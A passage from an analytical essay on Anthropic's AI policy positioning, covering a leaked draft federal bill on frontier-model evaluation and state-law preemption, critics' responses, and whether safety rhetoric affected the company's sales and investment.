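Developers would have had to hire outside evaluators, but the evaluators could have certified themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have decided every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have had to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB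 53, pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, and barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In June the company had said Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as its own proposal. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model, but credited it with good rules on company security and with addressing containment failures and automated AI research. Bores, whom the Anthropic-backed network had spent $15 million trying to elect, also criticized the draft.

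After the Fable 5 order and the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge involved, and its June outline had already listed court approval as one option for Congress. But in a document it had not published, the company chose some of the least constraining options from those it had offered in public. Critics could already see this kind of influence, which weakens regulation, in its 2024 letter on SB 1047.

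After the leak, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The next month, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. Here safety advocates influenced Anthropic, and their influence is easier to trace than influence in almost any other episode.

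### Customers and investors

Anthropic's annual rate of sales rose from about $3 billion in late May 2025, shortly before Huang criticized Amodei in Paris, to about $7 billion by October 21, a week after Sacks's post. Its valuation also rose, and Huang's company, Nvidia, agreed to invest.

These figures show that being called a doomer did not drive customers or investors away in large numbers. They are weak evidence about the effect of Sacks's attack, because nearly all of that sales growth came before it. They also can't show that talking about safety helped, since businesses were buying a great deal of AI from everyone and programmers especially liked Claude. A company with the same models whose chief executive never discussed safety might have grown just as fast.

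The attacks could easily have reduced Anthropic's sales without the loss being visible in these numbers. If Anthropic would have reached $7.7 billion without the controversy, the attacks cost it $700 million a year in sales, even though its sales still more than doubled in five months. Separating the effects would take more specific evidence, such as a survey of why customers chose or rejected Claude, or contract losses in industries close to the administration.

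The Pentagon dispute comes closest to showing how the positioning affected Anthropic politically, because Hegseth stated his reasons and Anthropic gave a court an estimate of its losses. But the dispute began with two contract terms, and Anthropic could have refused to remove them even if it had never published essays about AI's benefits and risks.
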